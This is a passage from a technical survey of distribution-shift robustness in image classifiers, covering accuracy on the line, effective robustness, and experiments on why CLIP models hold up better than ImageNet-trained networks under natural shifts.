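The first condition is the harder one to meet for documents. In a *ZIN* experiment on classifying land cover from satellite data, models trained outside Africa and tested in Africa scored 66.1% with location as side information but 62.5% with climate, which also helps to predict land cover. Pooled training scored 58.3%, and adding climate data as an ordinary input lowered this to 54.8%. The earlier text of a document is more like climate than location, because it also helps to predict the label. The opening sentences of a product review, for example, usually reveal whether the verdict will be favourable, so dividing reviews by their openings would make even a sound indicator of the verdict look unstable. A site's address or a page's date would be better side information, although an address can also predict the label, as a fan site's does. Ordinary next-word training does not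 penalise relations that change between such groups, and when a model can tell from the context that a spurious cue works, it minimises its loss by using the cue.

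## Comparisons across many trained models

The theorems establish what varied data makes possible, but not how much trained models depend on spurious features in practice. To find out, researchers have tested hundreds of models on two test sets, one similar to the training data and one collected differently, and looked for models whose accuracy drops less than the others' from the first to the second.

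### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. For each pair of original and shifted test sets, they trained models on data matching the original and varied the architecture, training time and number of examples. They plotted each model's accuracy on the original test set on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on the shifted one on the vertical axis. A model that was equally accurate on both would lie on the diagonal.

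Both axes use the probit scale, which replaces an accuracy with the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2, so a rise from 84% to 97.7% counts as much as a rise from 50% to 84%. On a plain percentage scale, a relation that looks straight at middling accuracies bends near the top, because a model at 98% on the original test can gain only two more points there but may still have ten to gain on the shifted test. The logit scale, which uses log-odds, has nearly the same effect as the probit scale.

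The points in many of the plots lie close to a straight line on the probit scale. In the table, $R^2$ is the share of variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Training data and original test | Shifted test | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes) | CIFAR-10.2, a later reproduction of the test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, ImageNet pictures with the same ten labels | 949 | 0.991 |
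| ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) | ImageNetV2, a reproduction of the test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW (satellite images, 2002 to 2013) | Images from 2016 to 2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam (wildlife photographs), models pretrained on ImageNet | Cameras absent from training | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | Cameras absent from training | 63 | 0.536 |

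This pattern is known as accuracy on the line. The lines mostly lie below the diagonal, so models lose accuracy, but their accuracy on the original test predicts how much. The iWildCam models trained from scratch follow their line only loosely.

On such a plot, a line through the Colored MNIST results for pooled training and IRM would slope steeply downwards, because pooled training beat IRM in the training environments by relying on colour and did far worse in the test environment. The upward lines in the table therefore suggest that the more accurate models did not gain their advantage from features that reduce accuracy on the shifted test. Either the models made little use of features like colour, or the tests did not make those features misleading.

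### Effective robustness and the ImageNet test sets

If better models do better on every test, a high score on a shifted test doesn't show that a model is especially robust. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of one model that scores 80% on the original test and 75% on the shifted one, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second model has higher accuracy on the shifted test, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with five for the first.

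Their remedy is to compare each model with the line. They fit a baseline $\beta$ to standard models, so that $\beta(x)$ is the shifted accuracy expected of a model with original accuracy $x$, and define the effective robustness of a model $f$ as

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)),$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is its accuracy on the original test and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ its accuracy on the shifted one. In rounded numbers, a typical model with 75% on ImageNet falls 12 points on ImageNetV2, so $\beta(0.75)=0.63$. A CLIP model that also has 75% on ImageNet falls only six points, to 69%. Its effective robustness is $0.69-0.63=0.06$, or six points.

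The size of the drop alone is not an adequate measure of robustness. Suppose the baseline has a slope of 1 on the logit scale and passes through the typical model above. A standard model with 90% accuracy on ImageNet would then be expected to score about 84% on ImageNetV2. Its accuracy also drops six points, but its effective robustness is zero.

Researchers use ImageNetV2 and several other test sets to measure how ImageNet models handle natural distribution shift, which comes from how people collected the images rather than from artificial corruption. The 2021 paper that introduced CLIP compared the best CLIP model with ResNet-101, a standard network trained on ImageNet, on five of these test sets. Both models scored 76.2% on ImageNet itself. CLIP did so "zero-shot", without training on ImageNet's labelled examples, by choosing the class whose name, written as a caption, best matched the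 image.

| Test set | Contents | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, collected by repeating ImageNet's procedure | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ObjectNet | Objects photographed in a variety of scenes | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| ImageNet-R | Renditions, such as paintings and sculptures | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified | 2.7% | 77.1% |

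No model in the earlier comparison by Taori and colleagues came close to this across so many tests. They evaluated 204 ImageNet models, 86 of which used a technique meant to increase robustness. Most of these techniques gave little or no effective robustness on natural shifts. Robustness to artificial corruptions such as noise and blur was only weakly correlated (0.24) with effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

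The main exception was training on more data, but its effect was inconsistent. On ImageNetV2 and similar photographic test sets, a model trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5 points of effective robustness, and one trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes gained 2.1. A ResNet-101 trained on JFT-300M, Google's internal set of 300 million images, had an effective robustness of −0.23 points. On ImageNet-R, the best model trained on extra data gained 29.1 points.

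CLIP's advantage varies too much between tests to be treated as one general property. ImageNet-A exaggerates it, because its makers chose pictures that a ResNet-50, a close relative of ResNet-101, misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that standard models weaker than that ResNet-50 score near chance on ImageNet-A, while above that level each additional point on ImageNet brings at least eight on ImageNet-A. On ImageNetV2, whose pictures are most like ImageNet's own, CLIP leads by only 5.8 points. It leads by 35 points or more on sketches and renditions, as the coverage explanation would predict, since such pictures are plentiful on the web. ObjectNet fits that explanation less easily, because its pictures are ordinary photographs of household objects and CLIP still leads by almost 40 points.

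### More data of the same kind

Miller and colleagues trained models on random subsets of CIFAR-10, from 1% to 80% of the training set. Larger subsets raised accuracy on both tests, and the models stayed on the same line ($R^2=0.99$). Longer training had the same effect. Taori and colleagues cut ImageNet's training set by factors of 2 to 32, and in a separate experiment cut the number of classes from 1,000 to as few as 125. Neither cut changed effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

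A simple model shows why this might happen. Miller and colleagues take labels $y=\pm1$ and inputs that follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $y\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. The shift changes the mean to $y(\alpha\mu+\beta\Delta)$ and the standard deviation to $\gamma\sigma$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length one and $\beta$ is now a number giving the size of the shift. For a linear classifier with weights $\theta$, the two accuracies obey

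$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_2)=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_1)+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit transformation. The first term is a straight line that every classifier shares. The second depends on the angle between the classifier's weights and the direction of the shift. If the weights were learned without any information about $\Delta$, this angle is almost a right angle when there are many dimensions. In 100,000 dimensions, its cosine is typically about 0.003, so the second term nearly vanishes.

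More examples from the original source turn $\theta$ towards $\mu$, which raises both $\mathrm{acc}_1$ and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ along the line. These examples contain no information about $\Delta$, so they cannot move the classifier off the line. Data from other sources might contain such information, and Miller and colleagues note that pretrained models could therefore lie above the line.

If web data moves a model off the line, the number of images is therefore not the reason. A billion more pictures from ImageNet's own distribution should produce a better model on the same line, so the content of the web data must differ from ImageNet's in some way that is relevant to the shift. The counting argument leads to the same conclusion, because extra examples from one environment add no equations. The experimental support is limited, however, because Taori and colleagues drew random subsets of a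 single dataset. They also suggest that size might begin to matter once accuracy on the original distribution is nearly saturated.

Pretraining on other images doesn't always move a model off the line either. Miller and colleagues further trained ImageNet-pretrained networks on three smaller datasets. On CIFAR-10 and FMoW, the networks became more accurate but stayed on the line for models trained from scratch. On iWildCam, they formed a different line. Miller and colleagues conjecture that ImageNet's varied camera angles teach an invariance to viewpoint. This would help with unfamiliar wildlife cameras in iWildCam but not with the satellite images in FMoW, which are all taken from directly overhead. That would be a small example of the invariance explanation, but they didn't vary the viewpoints to test it.

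### Where the line breaks

The clearest exception Miller and colleagues found is Camelyon17, where models detect tumours in tissue images and the shifted test set comes from a hospital absent from training. Hospitals stain and photograph their slides differently. Models with 95% accuracy on the original test set scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95% on the new hospital's images. The linear relationship is also weak for CIFAR-10 images with added Gaussian noise, where $R^2$ is 0.44. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same covariance as the images, $R^2$ rose to 0.93.

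In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found downward slopes within the cloud of points for Camelyon17. They took ten copies of one network that differed only in the random seed of their pretraining, and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. Within nearly every copy, accuracy at the new hospital fell as accuracy on the original test rose, though over a narrow range. They then trained more classifiers with a penalty that pushed each to rely on different features from the others. These classifiers covered a much wider range and showed the decline clearly, often after an initial rise.

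When Teney and colleagues plotted all ten copies together and kept only the classifiers trained for ten passes, the points formed a vertical streak with no visible trade-off. They argue that earlier studies missed inverse correlations because they sampled too few kinds of model, and that choosing models by their original accuracy discards those that would reveal the trade-off. This argument is also relevant to the ImageNet lines, because most of the models on them were published for their high ImageNet accuracy. Standard training methods produced inverse patterns, to different extents, on four of five further datasets, so the result doesn't depend on the unusual penalty, even if the most striking plots do.

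Label noise can also reverse the line, so that models with higher in-distribution accuracy have lower accuracy under shift. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), Sanyal and colleagues study linear classifiers under a shift that changes only nuisance features. They identify three conditions that together suffice to break the line: the classifier gives appreciable weight to some nuisance features, those weights point against the average direction of the shift, and the classifier separates the classes by only a small margin. In the equation of Miller and colleagues, $\theta^\top\Delta$ would then be substantially negative instead of close to zero. Fitting mislabelled examples can produce such weights, because the informative features predict the correct label and the classifier has to use other features to fit the wrong one. Web captions are noisy labels, so this exception matters more for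 web-trained models than one would expect from the close linear fits on ImageNet.

### Whether these tests can detect a spurious feature

A spurious feature may still be useful on the shifted test even if its relation to the label changes. For example, a classifier might use one invariant and one spurious feature, each with a mean equal to the label and unit variance in training. On the shifted test, the spurious feature's mean becomes $s$ times the label. If the classifier weights the invariant feature by 1 and the spurious one by $k$, its probit accuracy is $(1+k)/\sqrt{1+k^2}$ on the original test and $(1+sk)/\sqrt{1+k^2}$ on the shifted one.

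| | Ignores the spurious feature ($k=0$) | Weighs both equally ($k=1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Original test | 84% | 92% |
| Shifted test, relation halved ($s=0.5$) | 84% | 86% |
| Shifted test, relation gone ($s=0$) | 84% | 76% |
| Shifted test, relation reversed at half strength ($s=-0.5$) | 84% | 64% |

If the relation weakens by only half, the classifier that relies on the spurious feature still scores higher on both tests, so the two models lie on an upward-sloping line. A larger change is needed to reveal that reliance.

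Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, extend this objection to the benchmarks in general. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. A benchmark with a strong rising line is therefore misspecified as a test of such reliance, and they found that most of the leading datasets have one. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the problem with a model trained to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays. Many of the X-rays with a collapsed lung also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment after the diagnosis. A model that looks for the tube could do well at another hospital with the same practice and still miss the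 untreated patients who most need the diagnosis.

The choice of test can determine whether a study detects a weakness in adversarially trained networks, which learn to resist small deliberate changes to an image. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) found that these networks' accuracy on ImageNet-C, which adds noise and blur to ImageNet pictures, stayed in proportion to their ImageNet accuracy, but their accuracy on ObjectNet fell more than proportionally. The paper attributes the difference to greater reliance on spurious features, since ObjectNet breaks the usual association between objects and backgrounds and ImageNet-C leaves it in place.

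Across models, a positive correlation between original and shifted accuracy on a full test set can also hide a negative one on part of it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and searched each shifted test set for a subset where the correlation was negative. For chest X-rays from a hospital system absent from training, the correlation was 0.86 on the full test set and −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 images, about three quarters of the total. For wildlife photographs from a new location, it was 0.89 on the full set and −0.77 on a subset of 1,000 images, about a sixth of the total. On PACS, where the shifted test set consists of sketches, they found a clear negative correlation on only 6% of the images.

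A search for images that produce a negative correlation may well find some by luck, so the paper includes several checks. It selects the subsets with one group of models and measures the correlation on another, and the result held even when the two groups had different architectures. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the subsets are not just the hard cases. It is less certain that the images in each subset share a spurious feature. A residual category of pleural conditions appeared in 68% of the selected X-rays and 61% of all X-rays, a real difference but not enough to identify a type of patient.

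In the same paper, Salaudeen and colleagues tested zero-shot vision-language models on these subsets and found no reversal, with correlations from 0.62 to 1.00. They warn against taking this as evidence that web training removes spurious features. The models had not trained specifically on either the original or the shifted images, so there was no reason to expect a bias peculiar to the original set to appear. The models' web training data may also have included both sets.

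A test on which a feature still works cannot show whether varied data made a model drop that feature, because it cannot distinguish a model that dropped it from one that kept it. For someone who only wants to predict average accuracy on next year's photographs, it is reasonable to argue that a correlation that helps on nearly every natural test does no harm and should hardly be called spurious.

### Which accuracy to hold fixed

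Effective robustness compares models with equal accuracy on the original test, which matches the training data of ImageNet networks but not of CLIP. Miller and colleagues had already seen the effect of such a mismatch when they applied ImageNet networks to CIFAR-10 zero-shot, restricting predictions to the ten relevant classes. The results lay above the line for models trained on CIFAR-10 and closer to the diagonal. Two CLIP models were only slightly above the line and below the ImageNet networks. Not training on CIFAR-10 was enough to put a model above the line, and CLIP's more varied web data gave no extra benefit. Part of a model's effective robustness may therefore come from scoring lower on the original test because, unlike the baseline models, it wasn't trained on matching data.

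In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed that changing the original test can reverse which models appear more robust. They compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on 15 million captioned pictures from the YFCC collection, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. The YFCC models were generally more robust when the original test was ImageNet, but the ImageNet models were more robust when it was held-out YFCC pictures.

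They therefore replaced the line with a plane that predicts shifted accuracy from the accuracies $x$ and $y$ on both original tests:

$$\operatorname{logit}\beta(x,y)=w_x\operatorname{logit}(x)+w_y\operatorname{logit}(y)+b.$$

CLIP models trained on 15 million pictures from LAION, a public collection of web images and captions, had an average effective robustness of 5.96 points over four shifted tests when only ImageNet accuracy was held fixed, and 0.00 when both were. The plane also predicted ImageNet-R accuracy far better than the line did ($R^2$ of 0.982 versus 0.216). On larger LAION models that Shi and colleagues had not used to fit the plane, the average fell from 22.59 points to 1.30, though 7.49 points remained on ImageNet-R. They conclude that zero-shot CLIP models are not effectively more robust than standard classifiers.

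That conclusion is limited, because the CLIP models were still much better at recognising sketches and renditions than ImageNet networks with the same ImageNet accuracy. Only the part of this advantage that their accuracy on held-out web images did not predict disappeared. Held-out LAION images probably include many drawings, paintings and product pictures, so holding LAION accuracy fixed may also remove the benefit of varied data that the comparison was meant to find. And because LAION accuracy separates web-trained models from ImageNet models, adding it to the regression can absorb a gap between the two groups whatever its cause. The 56 models trained on mixtures of ImageNet and LAION reduce this second concern, since they too lie close to the plane, at 0.16 points on average. The result fits the coverage explanation well, but a model that had learned invariant features from the web would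 also do well on both held-out web images and sketches.

Refining the baseline cannot identify the cause, because CLIP and ResNet-101 differ in their images, captions, training objective, architecture and size all at once. Each point on the plot is also only a pair of averages, so two models that make equally many mistakes on each test occupy the same spot, even if one fails on animals away from grass and the other on animals in poor light. A model that no longer uses the grass cue, one whose training data only weakened the cue, and one that has seen the same animals indoors can all lie six points above the line. Finding the cause requires training models that differ in only one respect.

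## Experiments that change the training objective but not the images

Researchers can separate the effects of CLIP's training images and training objective by training one model on captions and another on class labels for the same images. Fang and colleagues did this in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, where they considered five possible causes of CLIP's robustness.

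| Possible cause | Test |
|---|---|
| Size of the training set (400 million images) | Earlier experiments with random subsets |
| Training distribution | ImageNet photographs against another collection, YFCC |
| Language during training | The same images with captions and with labels |
| Language at test time | Different prompts for one trained CLIP model |
| Contrastive loss | Image-only contrastive training on ImageNet |

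Architecture is not on the list because the paper that introduced CLIP had already found that it did not affect the robustness of CLIP models. Training set size also needed no new experiment, because the earlier work with random subsets had found that it did not change effective robustness.

### The same photographs with captions and with labels

The standard release of ImageNet contains no captions, so Fang and colleagues recovered them from Flickr. They started with a 2011 release that lists the web addresses of 14,197,122 images and kept the 642,147 Flickr images that belonged to the usual 1,000 classes. Flickr could still supply the title, description and tags of each. After removing images outside the standard training set and text containing profanity, they had a dataset of 463,622 captioned photographs, over a third of that training set, which they called ImageNet-Captions. The text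 includes the name of the class in 94% of cases.

They then trained one ResNet-50 to pick out each image's caption from all the captions in the batch, as CLIP does, and another to predict the class label. With all the images, the caption-trained model reached 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet and the label-trained model 48.7%, so comparing robustness at similar accuracy requires using the label-trained models that were given fewer images.

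| Training on ImageNet-Captions | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, all images | 31.5% | 24.0% | 10.9% | 2.7% | 9.1% |
| Labels, 30% of images | 29.3% | 23.1% | 10.8% | 3.6% | 6.0% |
| Labels, 40% of images | 33.8% | 27.6% | 13.0% | 4.7% | 7.9% |
| Labels, all images | 48.7% | 40.0% | 21.6% | 10.8% | 15.8% |

Judging by the two middle rows, a label-trained model that scored 31.5% on ImageNet would score roughly 25%, 12%, 4% and 7% on the four shifted tests. The caption-trained model scores slightly lower on three of these tests and two points higher on ObjectNet, so captions gave it no general advantage. Both kinds of model score far below OpenAI's CLIP.

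The two kinds of model probably fall on the same line because they learn nearly the same thing from the same images. If most cows in the images stand on pasture, then pasture correlates with the word "cow" in the captions just as it does with the label. The rest of the caption seems to act mainly as noise, which lowers accuracy much as a smaller training set would. When Fang and colleagues replaced each caption with a template such as "a photo of a cow", the contrastive model reached 50.5%, about the same as the label-trained model.

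Fang and colleagues also tested whether 463,622 captions were too few to learn language from. They initialized the text encoder from OpenAI's trained CLIP model, which had learned from 400 million captions, and trained only the image encoder from scratch. Accuracy on ImageNet rose to 38.3% with the text encoder frozen, but the models stayed on the same line. A text encoder trained on all of CLIP's captions therefore does not make a model robust if the images come from ImageNet. The test is less informative for sketches, because models with comparable ImageNet accuracy all score so low on them that a moderate benefit would be hard to see.

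### Image-only training on YFCC

The reverse experiment keeps images that produce robust CLIP models but removes most of the language. The images come from YFCC-15M, which contains 14.8 million Flickr photographs with English titles or descriptions. Fang and colleagues used an image encoder trained on these photographs with SimCLR, which ignores the text. SimCLR makes two altered copies of each picture and trains the encoder to produce similar outputs for the copies and different outputs for different pictures.

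Fang and colleagues then searched the titles and descriptions for the names of ImageNet classes. They kept the 1,694,125 images whose text matched exactly one class, 11.4% of the collection, and trained the encoder to classify them. This model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% on average under shift. A CLIP model with the same architecture, trained on all the images and captions, scored 37.9% and 19.9%. Each model's average under shift was about 53% of its ImageNet accuracy.

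Language still played a part, because the captions supplied the labels. But without the SimCLR stage, a classifier trained on the labelled images reached only 5.7% on ImageNet, so the classifier depended heavily on what the encoder had learned from images alone. Fang and colleagues conclude that captions contribute to robustness indirectly, by letting models train on images that nobody has labelled.

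Later comparisons of image-only and image-text training support this on a limited range of tests. *Data or Language Supervision* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained CLIP, which learns from images and captions, and DINO, which learns from images alone, using the same architecture and the same 10 million web images. With a linear classifier trained on each encoder, CLIP scored 65.8% on ImageNet and 53.0% on ImageNetV2, and DINO scored 66.4% and 53.5%. Captions helped elsewhere, raising accuracy at identifying car models from 54.1% to 74.7%. However, ImageNetV2 is a mild shift, and fitting a classifier to ImageNet labels could remove an advantage that CLIP has when it classifies by matching images to captions.

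*Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (Fan, Tong et al., 2025) trained image-only models and CLIP models at a larger scale, on the same 2 billion web images. With 5 billion or more parameters, the image-only models could beat CLIP on average at answering questions about pictures. Image-only models trained on ImageNet did worse and did not improve with size. This is good evidence that an encoder can learn broadly useful features from web images without captions, but question answering does not test natural distribution shift.

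### Prompts and contrastive losses

CLIP also uses language at test time, when it compares an image with prompts such as "a photo of a dog". Fang and colleagues ran more than a hundred experiments with one trained model, in which they varied the templates, class names and number of synonyms, and sometimes put random words around the class name. Some prompts increased effective robustness, but only by making the model much less accurate.

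Random guessing has the same effect. If a standard model scores 75% on ImageNet and 63% on ImageNetV2, replacing half its answers with random guesses among the 1,000 classes lowers its accuracies to about 37.5% and 31.5%. If the baseline has a slope of 1 on the logit scale, a standard model with 37.5% on ImageNet should score only about 25% on ImageNetV2. Guessing therefore adds six points of effective robustness, as many as CLIP had in the earlier example. The prompts that seemed to help did no better than this kind of mixing.

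Fang and colleagues tested the role of the contrastive loss by examining SimCLRv2, SimSiam and SwAV, three methods that learn from images alone, after pretraining on ImageNet. All three had little or no effective robustness. MAE, a non-contrastive method that learns by filling in hidden parts of an image, had somewhat more, though they did not determine why. It was still much less robust than CLIP.

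### One website, two ways of choosing photographs

These experiments indicate that the training images are the main cause of CLIP's robustness in the models tested, but they do not establish which property of the images is responsible. Fang and colleagues attribute the robustness to "the more diverse training distribution" in their abstract, but refer only to the choice of distribution in their conclusion. The conclusion's wording is closer to the evidence, because they did not measure diversity or train models on a series of datasets with increasing diversity.

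The two main datasets, ImageNet-Captions and YFCC, both come from Flickr, so the number of websites cannot explain the difference between them. One site can still contain many environments, but the way people chose the photographs may have determined how many of those environments remained in each dataset. YFCC-15M includes photographs of any subject, as long as the text is in English. ImageNet's compilers searched for particular classes and then paid people to look at each candidate and keep or reject it.

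Shirali and Hardt (2023), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, explain how this second step could make the images more alike. Let $T$ be the text that accompanies an image $X$, and let $S=1$ mean that the image enters the dataset. If the compilers look only at the text, then

$$P(X\mid T,\,S=1)=P(X\mid T),$$

so selection cannot favour one image over another with the same text. Annotators who see the image can prefer the most typical examples. Given two photographs captioned "our cow", they may keep the one with the whole animal in a field and reject the one with half an animal behind a shed.

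To test this, Shirali and Hardt rebuilt ImageNet from LAION by choosing images by their captions alone. The resulting dataset, LAIONet, has 822,000 images from 915 classes. In almost two-thirds of the classes, LAIONet's images were less alike than ImageNet's. Networks trained on ImageNet were 5 to 12 points less accurate on LAIONet, although CLIP's accuracy on the two datasets differed by only 2 points. Shirali and Hardt also compared three versions of ImageNetV2 and found that versions whose images annotators had selected less often were more similar to LAIONet.

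The evidence has two weaknesses. LAION's compilers had already used a CLIP model to discard images that matched their captions poorly, so the images did affect selection. The comparison also used CLIP to measure how similar two images are. Still, it lets us define "diversity" as more varied images of each class, even from a single site, which fits Fang and colleagues' result. Such variety is compatible with invariance, averaging and coverage.

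### Disagreements that come from the measure

Some replies to Fang and colleagues give more credit to language, the training task or architecture, but they measure something other than effective robustness. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, study datasets in which some classes are far more common than others. They call a model robust if its accuracy on a class depends little on how often the class appeared in training.

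By this measure, more informative captions made CLIP models trained on ImageNet-Captions both more robust and more accurate. The training task also mattered. A supervised network compares every image with all 1,000 classes, but a CLIP batch of 1,024 captions covers only about 600 of them, so an image of a rare class competes with fewer common classes at each step. When Wen and colleagues trained a supervised network to choose among a smaller random set of classes at each step, it became about as robust to imbalance as a CLIP model trained on class names alone.

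None of this contradicts Fang and colleagues, since a model might recognise rare and common animals equally well in photographs and equally badly in sketches. One of the experiments also varied diversity by degrees, which Fang and colleagues did not do. Wen and colleagues made several versions of LAIONet, each with about 450,000 images, by changing how closely a caption had to match its class. Looser matching gave more varied images within each class, and models trained on those images were more robust to imbalance. Testing models trained on the same series of datasets under natural shifts would directly test the claim about diversity.

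A newer claim that architecture matters also depends on how performance is measured. In *CLIMP*, Shabtay, Zimerman and colleagues (2026) replaced the transformers in CLIP with Mamba networks, which process an image or text as a sequence while updating a running summary. They trained Mamba and transformer models on the same 12 million captioned images. Average accuracy over five shifted test sets was 35.2% for the best Mamba model and 33.2% for the best transformer. On one of the five, ImageNet-O, a Mamba model scored 49.8%, against 42.3% for a CLIP model trained on a dataset 167 times as large. Shabtay and colleagues conclude that architecture can outweigh the amount of data.

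But those are raw accuracies, and the Mamba models were also more accurate on ImageNet itself. The Mamba model that scored 43.5% on ImageNet scored 37.0% on ImageNetV2, a drop of 6.5 points. The best transformer fell 6.3 points, from 40.7% to 34.4%. On this test the Mamba model looks more accurate but not more robust, and the transformer was ahead on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. The ImageNet-O result is stronger evidence for Mamba, but it is a single test, and the two kinds of model also had different pretrained text encoders. Giving the Mamba image encoder the transformer's text encoder removed its advantage in average accuracy across 28 other classification datasets, so the image architecture alone does not explain all the gains.

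### Where the disagreement is real

In *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) dispute the conclusion of Fang and colleagues. They argue that the contrastive loss and rich captions contribute to robustness in their own right, and prove this for linear encoders with a simplified loss.

Suppose a cow's shape is a feature with a mean of $+1$ or $-1$, depending on the label, and a standard deviation of 1. The background is a feature close to $+1$ or $-1$, and its sign matches the label in almost every training image. A supervised model relies more on the background because the background separates the classes more cleanly. The model's accuracy is at most two-thirds on test images with random backgrounds.

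A contrastive model also has to tell each cow's caption from the captions of other cows, which gives it a reason to learn how cows differ. In the linear model, the weight on a feature depends on how strongly it varies together in images and captions. The weight is $1+1=2$ for shape, because variation within a class counts as well as variation between classes, and almost 1 for the background. If $\varepsilon$ is the random variation in shape, the score in favour of the correct class is

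$$2(1+\varepsilon)+1=3+2\varepsilon\quad\text{or}\quad 2(1+\varepsilon)-1=1+2\varepsilon,$$

depending on whether the background agrees with the label. The score is positive, and the answer therefore correct, in 93% of the first cases and 69% of the second. The average is 81%, compared with 84% for a model that uses shape alone. The loss thus reduces the model's reliance on the background without removing it, which is less than the invariance explanation requires.

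Much of this benefit disappears if the captions contain only the word "cow" and don't describe the particular animal's appearance. The weight on shape then falls to 1, and the model is right only half the time when the background is misleading.

A second theorem of Xue and colleagues concerns learning about one class from images of another. Most pictures labelled "tree" may show green leaves, but a picture of a wolf may have bare trees behind it. If the caption mentions the bare trees, a contrastive model can learn that trees need not be green. A supervised model trained only on the label "wolf" tends not to learn this. The benefit requires varied data as well as language, because the caption helps only if some images contain bare trees.

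These theorems conflict with ImageNet-Captions less than the opposing conclusions suggest. A Flickr title such as "Reflected Duck" does not describe how this duck differs from others, so the theory gives little reason to expect it to help. It is still unclear whether web captions in general describe enough. Xue and colleagues' evidence from real images is modest. They trained small networks on top of frozen, pretrained encoders, using two collections of captioned images, and tested them on six ImageNet variants. The contrastive models were more robust relative to their accuracy on the original test, but that accuracy was lower, so under shift they were only about as accurate as the supervised models. Replacing the captions with labels reduced robustness, as the theory predicts.

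Two further studies find that the effect of the loss depends on the data. In *Caption supervision enables robust learners*, Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022) trained supervised models on labels obtained by searching captions for class names. On the web collections LAION-15M and CC-12M, these models were sometimes more robust than image-text models, but on YFCC they were always less robust. These results conflict with the simplest reading of Fang and colleagues, that the loss never matters, although the supervised YFCC model of Fang and colleagues benefited from SimCLR training on the whole collection.

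The choice of images made a large difference in the same study. An image-text model trained on 2 million random YFCC images scored 11.9% on ImageNet and averaged 5.4% under distribution shift. One trained on 2.3 million images whose captions named an ImageNet class scored 14.8% and 8.7%. Feuer and colleagues also warn that a line fitted to models with such low accuracy may not hold for more accurate ones when the loss changes. This warning applies to the ImageNet-Captions experiment too, because none of its caption-trained models came near CLIP's accuracy.

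*Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (Feuer, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) therefore used an easier task with 100 classes, on which both kinds of model can do well. Every image in its training collection, JANuS, has both a caption and a label. Models trained with the image-text loss never did better than models trained on labels, and with more data they did worse. A ResNet-50 trained on 2.4 million labeled images was about as robust as OpenAI's CLIP ResNet-50, which was trained on 400 million. Robustness here means average accuracy under shift, and a model specialized in the 100 tested classes has an obvious advantage over a general one.

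This second study's results match those of Fang and colleagues on language but not on architecture. Among networks trained only on ImageNet, VGG-16, a 2014 design, scored 25.1% on sketches, and the more recent VOLO scored 55.0%. VOLO is more accurate in general, but the 2023 paper reports that its gain under shift is larger than this would predict, and that some recent architectures no longer follow the old line. If so, architecture can affect effective robustness even when the images stay the same.

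The training images still affected accuracy under shift when the architecture and loss were fixed. On the 100-class task, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 95.6% on the original test and 50.5% under shift. Trained on about as many images from JANuS, it scored 90.8% and 65.5%. JANuS combines images from ImageNet, OpenImages, LAION and YFCC, but it also has roughly ten times as many examples of each tested class as ImageNet, because all its images belong to those 100 classes. The gain under shift may therefore come from the extra sources or from the additional examples per class.

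## Experiments that mix sources or vary diversity

In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) ran the most direct test of whether a CLIP model becomes more robust when its training images come from more parts of the web. They held the number of examples fixed and changed only where they came from, to separate the effect of extra sources from that of extra examples.

### Six sources and their mixtures

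Nguyen and colleagues assembled six collections of captioned images.

| Source | Origin | Image-text pairs |
|---|---|---|
| YFCC | Flickr | 14.8 million |
| LAION | Pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web | 15.5 million |
| CC-12M | Unspecified web pages | 9.6 million |
| RedCaps | 350 selected Reddit forums | 11.9 million |
| WIT | Wikipedia | 5.0 million |
| Shutterstock | A stock-image site | 15.5 million |

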